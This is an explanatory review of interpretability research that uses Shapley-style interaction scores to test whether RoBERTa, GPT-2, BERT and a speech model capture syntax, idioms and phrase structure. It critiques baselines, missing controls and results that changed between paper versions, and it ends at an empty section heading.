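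Recent work on language models has mostly settled on replacing removed tokens with the mask token, the symbol that masked models learn to fill in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for this choice in a model trained to predict masked tokens at every position. Such a model has often seen the mask in training and has learned to treat it as missing information. Autoregressive models have no equivalent token, and zero vectors and padding both fall outside their training distribution.

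*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also replaces words with a mask token and states that this removes their meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. This is plausible if the model was trained with the token. Otherwise, the token is itself an unfamiliar input.

The effect of masking also depends on the model's architecture. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses a zero vector as its mask for text classifiers. Masking the input once was enough when the classifier based its prediction on a single summary token. When the classifier averaged over all positions, masked positions still contributed to the average, so the mask had to be applied a second time to work well.

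A baseline that fails in one network may do well in another. The zero vector was a poor choice for SII on all three artificial languages, but among the best for RoBERTa, a masked model trained on ordinary text. This supports Ren and colleagues' warning against judging baselines by how natural they look, since networks differ in what they respond to.

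## Dependency trees from a model that judges acceptability

Jumelet and Zuidema got the zero vector's good result in a test on English with RoBERTa-base. They used a version with extra training on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), whose sentences come from linguistics publications. The model classifies each sentence as acceptable or unacceptable English. The unacceptable sentences break a rule of syntax, meaning or word form, so a model needs a good deal of grammar to do well.

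The argument from perfect accuracy doesn't apply here because the model makes mistakes. On held-out sentences from the same publications as the training data, its Matthews correlation coefficient is 69.7, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Nobody knows which pairs of words the model relies on, even for the sentences it judges correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore call the experiment a case study and warn against strong claims about faithfulness.

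### Ranking each word's head

They kept sentences of at most 14 tokens, because exact SII and STII scores require the model's output for every subset of the tokens, and 14 tokens have 16,384 subsets. They also dropped any sentence in which RoBERTa splits a word into pieces, since the pieces don't match the words of a dependency tree. About 60 per cent of the held-out sentences remained. The test therefore covers short sentences made of fairly common words.

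The reference trees come from spaCy's automatic parser. For each token except the main verb, which has no head, the researchers rank its interactions with the other tokens and record where its head ranks. They then average the results to get the ARR, as they did for the artificial languages.

For each word, only its head counts as a right answer. In *I mixed the sugar into the butter*, *the* depends on *sugar*, which depends on *mixed*. A strong interaction between *the* and *sugar* improves the score for *the*, but it can lower the score for *sugar*, because *the* may be chosen as its head instead of *mixed*. Jumelet and Zuidema say that this is one of many possible evaluations, and that a model probably uses other interactions too.

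They tried four baselines: a zero vector, the padding token, and two kinds of random words based on 100,000 sentences from Google Books. The first kind follows each word's overall frequency, and the second fills all the gaps jointly. They did not try words chosen to fit the remaining words, though they suggest a separate masked model could supply them.

Two of the earlier methods, Archipelago and the Hessian, were also excluded. Archipelago puts each token in one set, which doesn't suit a tree where several words can share a head. The Hessian required too much computation because it has an entry for every pair of input numbers. RoBERTa-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so a 14-token sentence would produce more than 115 million entries.

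### Far above chance, far below 1

| Baseline | Group ablation | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Random words, by frequency | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Random words, joint | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

Group ablation, the simplest method in the table, has the highest score, 0.757, when used with a padding token. SII with a zero vector is next, at 0.746. Jumelet and Zuidema had not expected scores close to 1, and they interpret the better results as a sign of strong alignment between interactions and dependency structure.

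Group ablation is also the least stable method. With random words as replacements, it drops to 0.518 and 0.491, roughly what a random ranking would give, while SII stays at 0.714 and 0.696. This is probably because group ablation scores each pair using only sentences in which just those two words are replaced. Two random words make most sentences unacceptable, and if the model classifies nearly all of them as unacceptable with similar confidence, its outputs can't show which pairs belong together. SII and STII average over thousands of contexts, which may leave them with enough informative comparisons.

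The zero vector's result is surprising, because on Dyck-2 it gave SII an ARR of only 0.555. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that it is a better neutral value in RoBERTa than in their small networks. That can't be the full explanation, because the better replacement value for RoBERTa depends on the method. Padding scores 0.055 higher than the zero vector with group ablation but 0.078 lower with SII. Group ablation replaces only two tokens, whereas SII also uses inputs in which most or all of the tokens are replaced. Perhaps RoBERTa handles a couple of padding tokens in a sentence well but not ten.

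For group ablation with padding, Jumelet and Zuidema report a rank correlation of −0.38 between ARR and sentence length. They find this unsurprising, since in a longer sentence more tokens could have the largest interaction with a given token. But ARR divides each rank by the number of possible ranks, so a random ranking scores about the same at any length, and having more candidates shouldn't by itself lower ARR much. The negative correlation suggests that agreement with the parse is weaker in longer sentences, whether because the model handles them differently or because their heads are harder to find.

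The correlation between ARR and the model's prediction of acceptability is 0.14 (p = 0.036). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that the structure they extracted only partly determines the model's understanding of the sentence. Even this weak correlation has a mundane explanation. When the model already rates the full sentence unacceptable, removing two words can't lower its output much further, so the scores for different pairs are closer together and their ranking is noisier.

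Those two numbers also suggest a sample of a little over 200 sentences, the size at which a correlation of 0.14 has that p-value. With so few sentences, the gap of 0.011 between group ablation and SII could easily be due to chance. The researchers give no margins of error.

### How far nearness alone would get

The chance level of 0.5 is too easy a comparison for an ARR of 0.75, because a score that reflected only distance would also rank many heads highly. Jumelet and Zuidema don't report how well such a score would do.

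Their example sentence, *I mixed the sugar into the butter*, can show the problem. The table lists the relative rank of each word's head under three made-up scores, none of which requires a language model. A token's score with itself ranks last, and tied tokens share the average of their ranks.

| Word | Head | Nearness alone | Importance alone | Links alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
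| the | sugar | 0.917 | 0.833 | 1 |
| sugar | mixed | 0.583 | 1 | 0.917 |
| into | mixed | 0.333 | 1 | 0.917 |
| the | butter | 0.917 | 0.667 | 1 |
| butter | into | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| **ARR** | | **0.76** | **0.86** | **0.96** |

The nearness column ranks a word's partners by how close they stand. The first *the* has two immediate neighbours, *mixed* and *sugar*, which tie for the top two places, so its head gets 5.5 out of 6. *Into* does badly because four words are nearer to it than *mixed* is. The average is 0.76, against 0.58 for a random ranking of seven tokens under the same rules. (Chance is above 0.5 because the token's score with itself always takes the bottom place, which the head therefore never occupies.)

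For this sentence, Jumelet and Zuidema report an ARR of 0.93, using group ablation with padding. That is well above 0.76, so nearness alone doesn't explain it. But they chose the sentence as an example of a high ARR, and while it illustrates the problem, one sentence isn't enough to estimate how much of the average over all the sentences comes from nearness.

The figure of 0.93 is slightly odd, because six whole-number ranks, each divided by 6, can average 0.92 or 0.94 but nothing in between. Leaving out each token's score with itself would make 0.93 possible, as 28 points out of 30. Nearness alone would then score 0.72 and chance would score 0.5, so the comparison would be much the same.

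In a related experiment, *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) compared language models' pair scores with hand-checked dependency trees. In the English newspaper text it used, 49 per cent of dependencies join adjacent words, rising to 53 per cent in sentences of up to ten words. Trees built from the models' scores did about as well as connecting each word to the next.

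In a ten-token sentence, each link between neighbours scores at least 0.94 under the nearness ranking. If half of the links join neighbours, nearness needs an average of only 0.57 on the other half to match the best result on CoLA, 0.757. Chance at that length already gives 0.56, and a head two words away in the middle of the sentence scores 0.72. So nearness alone could plausibly equal or beat every figure in the results table. This is a rough calculation, and example sentences from linguistics may differ from newspaper prose, but anyone who reads 0.757 as evidence of syntax needs to show that nearness alone would score lower.

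Computing the missing control, the nearness ARR for the same sentences, would require only the parses, without running RoBERTa.

The measured ARR fell as sentences got longer, which may count against nearness as the full explanation. If words were ranked by nearness alone, a head two words away in mid-sentence would score 0.58 in a seven-token sentence and 0.81 in a fourteen-token one, because the longer sentence has more words farther away. But longer sentences also contain longer links, so it isn't clear whether a pure nearness score would rise or fall with length.

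### Heads are often the important words

The importance column in the table shows a problem specific to group ablation. Suppose that removing each word lowers the acceptability score by its own fixed amount, whatever else is in the sentence, so the model has no interactions. Suppose also that *mixed* matters most, followed by *sugar*, *butter* and *into*, with *I* and the two articles last.

Group ablation scores each pair as the sum of its two words' amounts, so each word's partners rank in order of their own importance. *Mixed* ranks first for every other word and is the head of three of them. This ranking has an ARR of 0.86, even though no two words affect each other in the model. SII and STII would be zero for every pair, so they would give no ranking.

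This makes SII's 0.746 better evidence of joint effects than group ablation's 0.757. (The objection depends on the printed formula. The results on artificial languages don't fit that formula, and if the published numbers come from a full second difference, the fixed amounts cancel and the objection lapses.)

Importance and nearness can also work together. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes earlier work by Kamp and colleagues on attributions for single words, in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The attribution methods gave different weights to nouns, determiners and punctuation, yet often converged on the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues suspected that the methods might favour certain positions because they are close to an important word. A pair score with similar biases would favour important words nearby, which are often heads. In the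 butter sentence, a suitably weighted mixture of importance and nearness can reach 0.93, though neither does alone.

The last column shows a score that follows the tree exactly, with the same value for every linked pair and zero for the rest. Its ARR is 0.96 rather than 1 because *sugar*, *into* and *butter* each have a dependent that ties with their head, and the measure gives no credit for dependents. If two of those three words interacted slightly more with the dependent than with the head, the total would be 28 out of 30, the reported 0.93. The result for this sentence could therefore come from interactions that match the tree perfectly. The average of 0.757 is much lower.

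### The parser's tree is a guess

Every ARR on CoLA also depends on spaCy's parses. Hoover and colleagues used trees annotated by hand, but an automatic parser makes mistakes, often with prepositional phrases. A parser might attach *into* to *sugar*, as though the phrase described the sugar. That error would raise the nearness score for the butter sentence from 0.76 to 0.86, because *into* would then be attached to the word next to it. A model that correctly linked *into* to *mixed* could get a lower score for doing so.

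Linguists also disagree about what the correct tree is, and an ARR always measures agreement with one way of drawing it. On the analysis used here, *butter* depends on *into*, which depends on *mixed*. Universal Dependencies, a scheme designed to work across languages, makes *butter* depend directly on *mixed* and *into* depend on *butter*. Under that scheme, nearness alone scores 0.72. Hoover and colleagues found that connecting neighbours recovers 49 per cent of the links in their newspaper text but 42 per cent in English sentences annotated with Universal Dependencies. The texts differ as well as the schemes, so the gap isn't due only to convention.

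CoLA deliberately includes many ungrammatical sentences, and a parser produces a tree for those too. If a sentence is missing a verb or has its words in an impossible order, there may be no correct tree to compare with, and a low ARR would be weak evidence about the model. This could also contribute to the weak correlation between ARR and acceptability.

Even with perfect trees, the task would reveal only some of the grammar a model has learned, because the interaction scores measure effects on a judgement of acceptability. *I mixed the sugar into the butter* and *I mixed sugar into the butter* are both acceptable, so a model could have learned the link between *the* and *sugar* even if that link has little effect on the output. In later work on larger models, Baniecki and colleagues compare interactions with pairs that people marked as related. This avoids the parser but makes the result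 depend on the annotators' choices.

### The attribution generalisation problem

The tests on artificial languages were a poor predictor of which methods could be trusted on real text, although that was their purpose. Group ablation with jointly sampled fillers scored 0.938 on Dyck-2 but 0.491 on CoLA, while SII with a zero vector scored 0.555 on Dyck-2 and 0.746 on CoLA.

Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, and regard it as open for explanation methods in general, including interaction scores. A researcher who shows that a method is faithful in a small setting where the right answer is known still needs a reason to think it will remain faithful in a large model where the answer is unknown.

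They offer two explanations for the mismatch. One is that the results on artificial languages didn't predict how the methods would behave on RoBERTa. The other is that the methods work on RoBERTa as those results predicted, and the scores are lower because RoBERTa makes less use of dependency structure than one might have expected.

The second reading explains only part of the pattern. If RoBERTa used dependencies less than the small networks used matching brackets, a good method's ARR should fall towards chance. That could explain why SII with joint sampling drops from 0.923 to 0.696. It can't explain why SII's score rose with the zero vector, so for that baseline at least, the behaviour on Dyck-2 did not carry over. Weaker use of syntax also doesn't readily explain why group ablation falls to chance with random words while SII, applied to the same model with the same kind of fillers, stays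 around 0.7.

Some findings from Dyck-2 did carry over to CoLA. With a zero-vector baseline, Integrated Hessians were weak on both, at 0.591 and 0.577. SII and STII gave fairly similar results in both settings, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the choice of baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema think it would be premature to dismiss small artificial tasks, and propose studying which properties of a task make its results transfer.

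Several differences might explain why the ranking of the methods changed. The small networks read symbols one at a time and learned a single rule perfectly. RoBERTa learned from a large body of ordinary text before it was trained on CoLA, and it still makes mistakes. A bracket has exactly one partner, while a word can have a head and several dependents. Because all of these things changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them affected the ranking.

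Jumelet's 2024 thesis repeats the CoLA study with the same numbers and adds a third possible reading. When a method finds no sign that a model has learned a construction, the model or the method may be at fault, but researchers may also be wrong to assume that fluent English requires the construction in the form they are testing. For CoLA, this would mean that a dependency tree is the wrong thing to look for, even in a model that handles grammar well.

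The thesis also describes an artificial corpus that is much closer to English than brackets are in vocabulary and complexity. Jumelet and Zuidema derived a probabilistic grammar with more than two million rules from a large collection of real text, generated the corpus from that grammar, and trained language models on it. The researchers therefore know the grammar that produced the sentences. They didn't compute interaction scores for these models. Jumelet suggests doing this next, and varying the grammar's complexity to see whether explanations become less faithful as the models become less accurate.

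Looking back, Jumelet writes that using feature interactions to find hierarchical structure "may have been suboptimal". When the study began in 2021, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal components, was still new. Jumelet thinks that methods closely tied to those components may have fewer problems with faithfulness, though attributions can still be useful as a higher-level description.

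Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the CoLA test that controls for how near the words are to each other. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study of GPT-2 and BERT, comes closest. It relates STII to syntactic distance while taking the words' positions into account.

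## Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

The idea of relating interactions to syntactic distance while holding word position fixed began with LSTMs. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, applied it to an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia text. Their score removes no words. It relies on a technique that estimates how much of the network's memory comes from a chosen set of words. They apply the technique to word A, to word B and to both together, and measure how far the joint contribution departs from the sum:

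‖h(A, B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A, B)‖.

Here h is a contribution to the memory, a list of 400 numbers, and the double bars stand for the list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Words close together scored highest, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart. Within those groups, the score generally fell as syntactic distance grew. This held for both open word classes, such as nouns, and closed ones, such as determiners, and the pattern was clearest for words far apart.

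Singhvi and colleagues applied the same design to GPT-2 and BERT, using STII as the score. Their main result on syntax reversed between versions. In the March 2024 preprint, they reported that BERT's interactions followed syntax and GPT-2's did not, but in the version published in July 2025, they reported the opposite.

### Matching pairs for position

The texts are Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. For the published version, Singhvi and colleagues cut each sentence to 20 tokens and parsed the text with spaCy. They scored pairs of tokens by their joint effect on the model's prediction of a third token, which is the next one for GPT-2 and a hidden one for BERT-base.

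For every pair, they record the distance between its two tokens and the distance from the predicted token to the nearer of the two. They then group the pairs that match on both distances and look for an effect of syntax within each group.

In *The waiter brought cold soup*, for example, *brought cold* and *cold soup* are both adjacent pairs, but *cold* depends directly on *soup*, while *brought* and *cold* are two syntactic links apart. If GPT-2 predicts the word right after each pair, both pairs belong to the same group, so proximity in the sentence can't explain a difference between their scores. The CoLA test did not include this control.

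For GPT-2, the gap and the prediction distance determine the relative positions of all three tokens, because the predicted token always follows the pair. For BERT, the same two distances can describe different arrangements. With a gap of two and a prediction distance of one, the hidden word may be between the two tokens, as *cold* is between *brought* and *soup*, or outside them, one step from the nearer token and three from the farther. Both cases fall in the same group, though a model might well treat them differently. The matching is therefore looser for BERT, which also has the less orderly results.

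### A score without a sign

SII and STII are defined for models that output a single number, but a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, roughly 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 30,000 for BERT. Singhvi and colleagues compute an interaction for each probability separately, then take the norm of the resulting vector as the overall score.

For example, suppose the model predicts the word after *The waiter brought cold* from a vocabulary of three words, and the pair being scored is *brought* and *cold*.

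| Words kept, besides *The waiter* | soup | weather | news |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *brought* only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *cold* only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second difference | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The last row has a length of 0.62. Singhvi and colleagues divide by the length of the prediction from the full text, here 0.81, which gives a score of 0.76. (That is for one context. STII would average the last row over contexts before taking its length.)

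The length is never negative, so it can't distinguish two words that reinforce each other from two words where one reverses the other. This loses little information, because the second differences have no overall sign. Every row of probabilities adds up to 1, so the second differences must add up to 0, and any interaction that favours *soup* has to count against at least one other word.

Dividing by the length of the vector of predicted probabilities tends to raise scores wherever the model is unsure of the next word, whatever the grammar of the words before it. The vector's length is about 0.9 when the model gives one word a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when it spreads probability evenly over 100 words. The same change in the probabilities therefore counts about nine times as much in the second case.

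### What the printed formulas would compute

Anyone who tried to reproduce the score from the published formulas alone would get stuck. Singhvi and colleagues print it as

STII(A, B) = ‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖,

and define φ(A) as the Shapley value of a set A, the average change in the output when A joins a set of other tokens. Adding no tokens changes nothing, so φ(∅) is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

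The top half doesn't work under that definition either. In *not very good*, the Shapley values of *not* and *good* are −2.3 and 1.2, and the value of the two treated as one unit is −1.2. The formula combines these into −0.1, but the pair's STII is −2.8. In general, a joint effect that belongs to exactly two words cancels out of the formula, whereas an interaction score should capture that effect.

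The formula does make sense if φ(A) means the output after A is removed from the text. Then φ(∅) is the output for the full text, which matches how the denominator is described in words, and the numerator is an ordinary second difference with every other word in place. For *not* and *good* that gives −2.4. But this still covers only one context, whereas the index Dhamdhere and colleagues defined averages over many, and neither version of the paper gives the weights for that average.

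The published version does print weights for the Shapley value, but they are inverted. The formula multiplies the term for each set S by the number of sets of the same size, whereas Shapley's formula in effect divides by that number. With 20 tokens, a context of nine other tokens would get 92,378 times the weight of the empty context instead of 1/92,378 of it. The preprint has the usual weights.

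This may be only a misprint. Singhvi and colleagues estimate the averages by adding tokens in random orders, which produces the right weights even if they are never written out. Still, the text doesn't make clear which quantity they computed, and this matters when the two versions give different results.

### Nearby pairs interact more

Position has the clearest effect in the study. STII falls as the two tokens get farther apart and as the pair gets farther from the predicted token. As the distance increases from one to six, average STII falls from roughly 0.62 to 0.48 in GPT-2 and from roughly 0.28 to 0.21 in BERT.

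Singhvi and colleagues call the fall with prediction distance "dramatic". They infer that the models treat distant context as a bag of words, meaning that each distant word adds its own contribution regardless of how it combines with the others. The numbers hardly support so strong a reading. The drop is about a quarter, and a true bag of words would have a score of zero. (Some of what remains at a distance of six could be sampling error, because errors in either direction make a list longer, so even a pair with no interaction would get a positive score.)

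The higher averages also don't show that GPT-2 combines words less additively than BERT, though the preprint draws roughly that conclusion. The scores are divided by the length of the prediction, which complicates the comparison. BERT sees the words on both sides of the gap and can often be more confident about what fills it, which would lower its scores even if the underlying interactions were the same size.

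### Correlations below 0.1

Singhvi and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, between syntactic distance and STII within each position group. A negative correlation means that pairs closer together in the tree interact more. They include a syntactic distance only if at least 50 pairs in the data have it. They report a group only if some pair in it has a direct dependency link and the correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

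| | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reported, out of 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Negative correlations | 15 | 5 |
| Positive correlations | 0 | 5 |
| Range | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Average of the reported groups | −0.07 | −0.005 |

From this they conclude that autoregressive models, but not masked ones, show "a strong correlation" between interaction and syntactic proximity.

By ordinary standards the correlation is very weak, too weak to recover a parse from. A value of −0.09 means that syntactic distance accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of the scores. If the rankings behave roughly like those of two normally distributed quantities, someone who compared two token pairs from the same group and guessed that the one closer in the tree had the higher STII would be right about 53 per cent of the time at −0.09 and about 52 per cent at −0.05.

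All 15 of GPT-2's correlations have the same sign, which is some evidence for the result, but they amount to far fewer than 15 separate confirmations because the groups overlap. For example, the pair *brought cold* appears at a prediction distance of one when GPT-2 predicts the next word, and again at a distance of two when it predicts the word after that.

Statistical significance doesn't add much either, because any nonzero correlation becomes significant with enough data. A correlation of 0.02, the smallest in BERT's results, needs about 9,600 token pairs. The usual test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same sentence share words, a topic and often a token.

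The correlation might understate the role of syntax. Errors in spaCy's parses and in the estimated STII scores both pull it towards zero. The correlation also pools every syntactic distance. If a model combined each word with its head and treated all other pairs alike, there would be no trend from three links to six, and the correlation would understate the difference between linked and unlinked pairs. Singhvi and colleagues don't report that difference, which would be more direct evidence.

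Word class might have the opposite effect. Determiners are nearly always close to their nouns in the tree, so a model that handled determiners differently from other words would show a correlation with syntactic distance even if it did not use the syntactic link. Saphra and Lopez separated open from closed word classes for the related reason that the two differ in how predictable they are in context. Singhvi and colleagues match only for position.

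If the published numbers are right, syntactically close words have a slight and fairly regular tendency to interact more in GPT-2, but no clear tendency in BERT.

### Two versions, opposite answers

The finding on syntax has changed over three versions. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a 2023 workshop abstract, linked syntax to masked models and described autoregressive models as favouring recent words. In the March 2024 preprint, Singhvi and colleagues again found the effect in BERT. Their introduction attributes a "strong correlation" to masked models "but not" autoregressive ones. The results section makes a weaker claim, that all the significant correlations are negative and that they are stronger in BERT, particularly for tokens far apart. The published paper reports the effect in GPT-2 and correlations of mixed sign in BERT.

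| | Preprint, March 2024 | Published version, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum text length | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Method | "first-order approximation" based on STII | STII estimated from random orders |
| Stand-in for a removed token | the tokenizer's padding token | none named for text |
| Model that follows syntax | BERT | GPT-2 |

Both versions use the same two models, corpus, parser, matching for position and rules for reporting a group. The published paper doesn't mention the earlier result, and no version explains the change.

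Singhvi and colleagues suggest that BERT's signs are mixed because masked models may handle nearness in the text in less intuitive ways, entangling it with nearness in the tree. This is a guess about the new result, and it doesn't explain the old one. Other parts of the interpretation fit either outcome. Both versions use nearly the same words to describe interaction as a syntactic alternative to the way autoregressive models encode distance, but one uses this description to support an effect in BERT and the other to support an effect in GPT-2.

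The published version also cites Saphra and Lopez as having shown that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently than masked models. Saphra and Lopez did find that interactions in an autoregressive LSTM followed syntax, but they tested no masked model, so their study can't support the comparison.

Any explanation beyond this is conjecture. Cutting texts to 20 tokens leaves many Wikipedia sentences without an ending. This might disturb BERT more than GPT-2, because BERT learned from passages with words on both sides of the one it had to predict, whereas GPT-2 always works from unfinished text. That could weaken BERT's correlation, but it would not explain a stronger correlation for GPT-2.

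The change of method might matter more. The preprint doesn't explain its "first-order approximation", but the printed formula suggests a second difference taken with the rest of the text intact. If so, the preprint's scores came from texts with at most two tokens replaced, while the published scores came from texts with many replaced, because STII gives most weight to contexts with few words left. BERT was trained on passages with about 15 per cent of the tokens selected for prediction, so its reaction to a text that is mostly padding may have little to do with syntax. Again, this explains the BERT results better than the GPT-2 results.

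The choice of token that stands in for removed tokens could affect the scores for either model. GPT-2 has no padding token by default, so the researchers must have assigned one for the preprint, and a different choice in the later experiments would have changed every score. On the bracket language Dyck-2, changing the stand-in token alone moved SII from near chance to a perfect ranking.

A programming error in one of the versions is also possible. Swapped model labels seem unlikely, because they would also have reversed the average interactions, which are higher for GPT-2 in both versions.

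Rerunning the experiment with one thing changed at a time would probably settle the matter. Covering every combination of the two text lengths, two methods and two stand-ins would take eight runs per model, and the models are small by current standards. Until someone does this, neither version is good evidence that masked and autoregressive models differ in how they use syntax. The weak negative correlation in GPT-2 is slightly better supported, since it seems to appear in the preprint's results section too.

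Even if the result were settled, it would cover only one autoregressive model, GPT-2, and one masked model, BERT. The two models differ in their tokens, their training data and what they learned to predict, and a difference between their results could come from any of these. For example, BERT's training data included Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences, while GPT-2's developers left it out.

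### Idioms and co-occurrence

The study's results on multiword expressions are easier to believe. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find these expressions and sort them into strong ones (idioms such as *close call*) and weak ones (familiar combinations such as *near miss*).

They compared pairs of tokens inside the same expression with the average over all pairs, again matching for the distance between the two tokens and their distance from the predicted token. In both GPT-2 and BERT, pairs in weak expressions scored above average, and pairs in strong expressions scored higher still. The effect was larger when the predicted token was close to the pair.

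Co-occurrence alone should give strong and weak expressions about the same score, so the extra interaction in strong expressions suggests that something about their meaning matters too. A model can roughly predict what follows *near miss* by adding the separate effects of *near* and *miss*. Doing the same for *close call* would favor words related to telephones.

The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the two groups are in other respects. Singhvi and colleagues describe weak expressions as distributionally similar to strong ones, but they don't match individual expressions by how often their words occur together. If the strong expressions in Wikipedia are also the more fixed ones, co-occurrence could still account for part of the gap. Comparing strong and weak expressions with equal frequencies and equally predictable second words would be more convincing.

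Longer idioms raise a related problem. When GPT-2 predicts the token after *kick the*, the words *kick* and *the* together raise the probability of *bucket* in a way that neither does alone. This interaction occurs inside a strong expression, right next to the prediction, and a model could produce it by memorizing a common three-word string without representing the idea of dying. This might be one reason the effect is larger close to the predicted token.

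The gap between weak expressions and average pairs is less informative because familiarity and syntax could both contribute to it. Words in an expression are usually close together in the dependency tree, while the average includes many pairs of unrelated words. Syntax alone probably can't explain the gap, since the correlations with syntactic distance are so weak.

Singhvi and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model treats a phrase less compositionally, meaning that it relies less on the meanings of the parts to build the meaning of the whole. But meanings can be composed in ways other than adding up separate contributions. *Not good* is compositional, yet its two words interact strongly because *not* reverses *good*. The comparison between strong and weak expressions avoids some of this difficulty, since neither group consists of negations, but an interaction score alone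 can't identify an idiom.

The idiom results also changed between versions, though less drastically. In all three versions, tokens in the same expression tend to interact more than average in both models, if not at every distance. In the 2023 abstract, the effect was stronger in autoregressive models. In the preprint, it was consistent across positions in BERT but appeared in GPT-2 only at larger distances, and Singhvi and colleagues suggested that other factors dominate at shorter ones. In the published version, it is consistent in both models.

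### Pieces of one word

In an appendix that is in the preprint but not the published version, Singhvi and colleagues report tests of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, on English, German and Turkish. In all three languages, adjacent pieces of the same word interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. If strong interaction meant that two tokens belong together, pieces of the same word should have scored very highly. The three languages build words in very different ways, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of English spelling.

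Their explanation is that a piece of a word is easy to guess from its surroundings, so removing it loses little information. By contrast, idioms often consist of common words that change meaning when combined.

This explanation needs some care because redundancy is itself a form of interaction. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two pieces is present and 0 when both are missing. Each piece is completely predictable from the other, and the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. This is the same size as the interaction in a model that needs both pieces, and the score ignores the sign because it is a length. Predictability lowers the score only if the information also comes from the other words in the text, so that removing both pieces changes the output little.

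Singhvi and colleagues also report that STII rises with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the token, and rises more steeply for tokens that are pieces of one word. They conclude that interactions grow as the model becomes less certain. Part of this relationship may come from how the score is calculated, because dividing by the length of the prediction vector inflates the score when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is often when the loss is high.

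The result might also help explain BERT's mixed correlations. When spaCy's words don't line up with a model's tokens, the researchers give overlapping tokens a syntactic distance of zero, so pieces of the same word count as the closest pairs. If these pieces interact weakly in BERT, as they do in XLM-RoBERTa, they would make the correlation more positive, even if BERT combined whole words in line with the grammar. Leaving out these pairs would be a simple check. This effect of word pieces wouldn't explain the reversal, because both versions follow the same rule.

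### Sounds in a speech model

Singhvi and colleagues also applied STII to Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, using about 20 minutes of English recordings and replacing removed sound with silence. They compared only consecutive slices of sound, which kept distance constant. Slices around a consonant-vowel boundary interacted more than slices around a boundary between two consonants. This fits the finding in phonetics that a vowel's sound depends heavily on the neighbouring consonants. Consonants made with a more open mouth, such as *w* and *l*, also tended to interact more with their neighbours than consonants that block the air, such as *p*, though with exceptions. Unlike the result on syntax, the difference between the two kinds of boundary appears in both the preprint and the published version, even though the researchers changed the software they used to locate sounds in the recordings.

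## Phrase trees built from interaction scores

Zhang and colleagues, who used the *green hand* example, look for phrases instead of dependency links. They extend the pair score to groups of any size and use it to build a tree over the whole sentence, which they can then compare with a parser's constituency tree.

### A phrase as a single player

Their method glues the words of a group together, so that the group enters or leaves the input as one player. The interaction benefit of a group S is the Shapley value of the glued group minus the values its words have separately:

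B(S) = φ([S]) − Σ φ(a), summed over the words a in S.

Here [S] is the glued group, and each φ(a) is computed in a smaller game where the other words of S are always absent. The words outside S take part as usual in every game.

In *not very good*, the pair *very good* has a Shapley value of 1.8 when it is treated as a single player and *not* is the only other player. *Very* has a value of 0 when *good* is removed, and *good* has a value of 0.5 when *very* is removed. The benefit of grouping the two words is 1.8 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is also the pair's SII score.

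The match holds for any two words. SII also treats the pair as one player among n − 1, and removing either word also leaves n − 1 players, so all the weights match.

For longer groups, the benefit is the sum of all joint effects within the group. For all three words, it is the output for the full phrase minus the sum of the outputs for each word alone, which is −0.4 − (−1 + 0 + 2) = −1.4.

### Merging neighbours

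The tree grows from the bottom up. At first every word is a unit of its own.

1. For each pair of adjacent units, compute the benefit between them, which is the benefit of the combined group minus the benefit inside each unit.
2. Divide its absolute size by a total: that same size, plus the sizes of the interactions with the next unit on either side, plus the sizes of the two units' own Shapley values.
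3. Merge the two neighbours with the highest ratio into one unit.
4. Repeat until a single unit covers the sentence.

The ratio favours pairs whose joint effect is large compared with everything else the two units do. For a pair a and b, with a′ to the left of a and b′ to the right of b, it is

r(a, b) = |B(a, b)| / ( |B(a, b)| + |B(a′, a)| + |B(b, b′)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)| ).

| Neighbours | Benefit between them | Rest of the total | Ratio |
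|---|---|---|---|
| not–very | 0.3 | 1.3 + 2.3 + 0.7 | 0.07 |
| very–good | 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.7 + 1.2 | 0.37 |

*Very* and *good* merge first and *not* joins them, so the tree is [not [very good]]. That is also the usual grammatical analysis.

The benefit at the second merge is −1.4 − 1.3 = −2.7. Of this, −2.4 is the joint effect of *not* with *very good*. The other −0.3 arises because *very* and *good* interact slightly less when *not* is absent. Zhang and colleagues separate these two parts for every merge, so a reader can tell whether two phrases affect each other directly or mostly change the interactions within each other.

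### What the adjacency rule supplies

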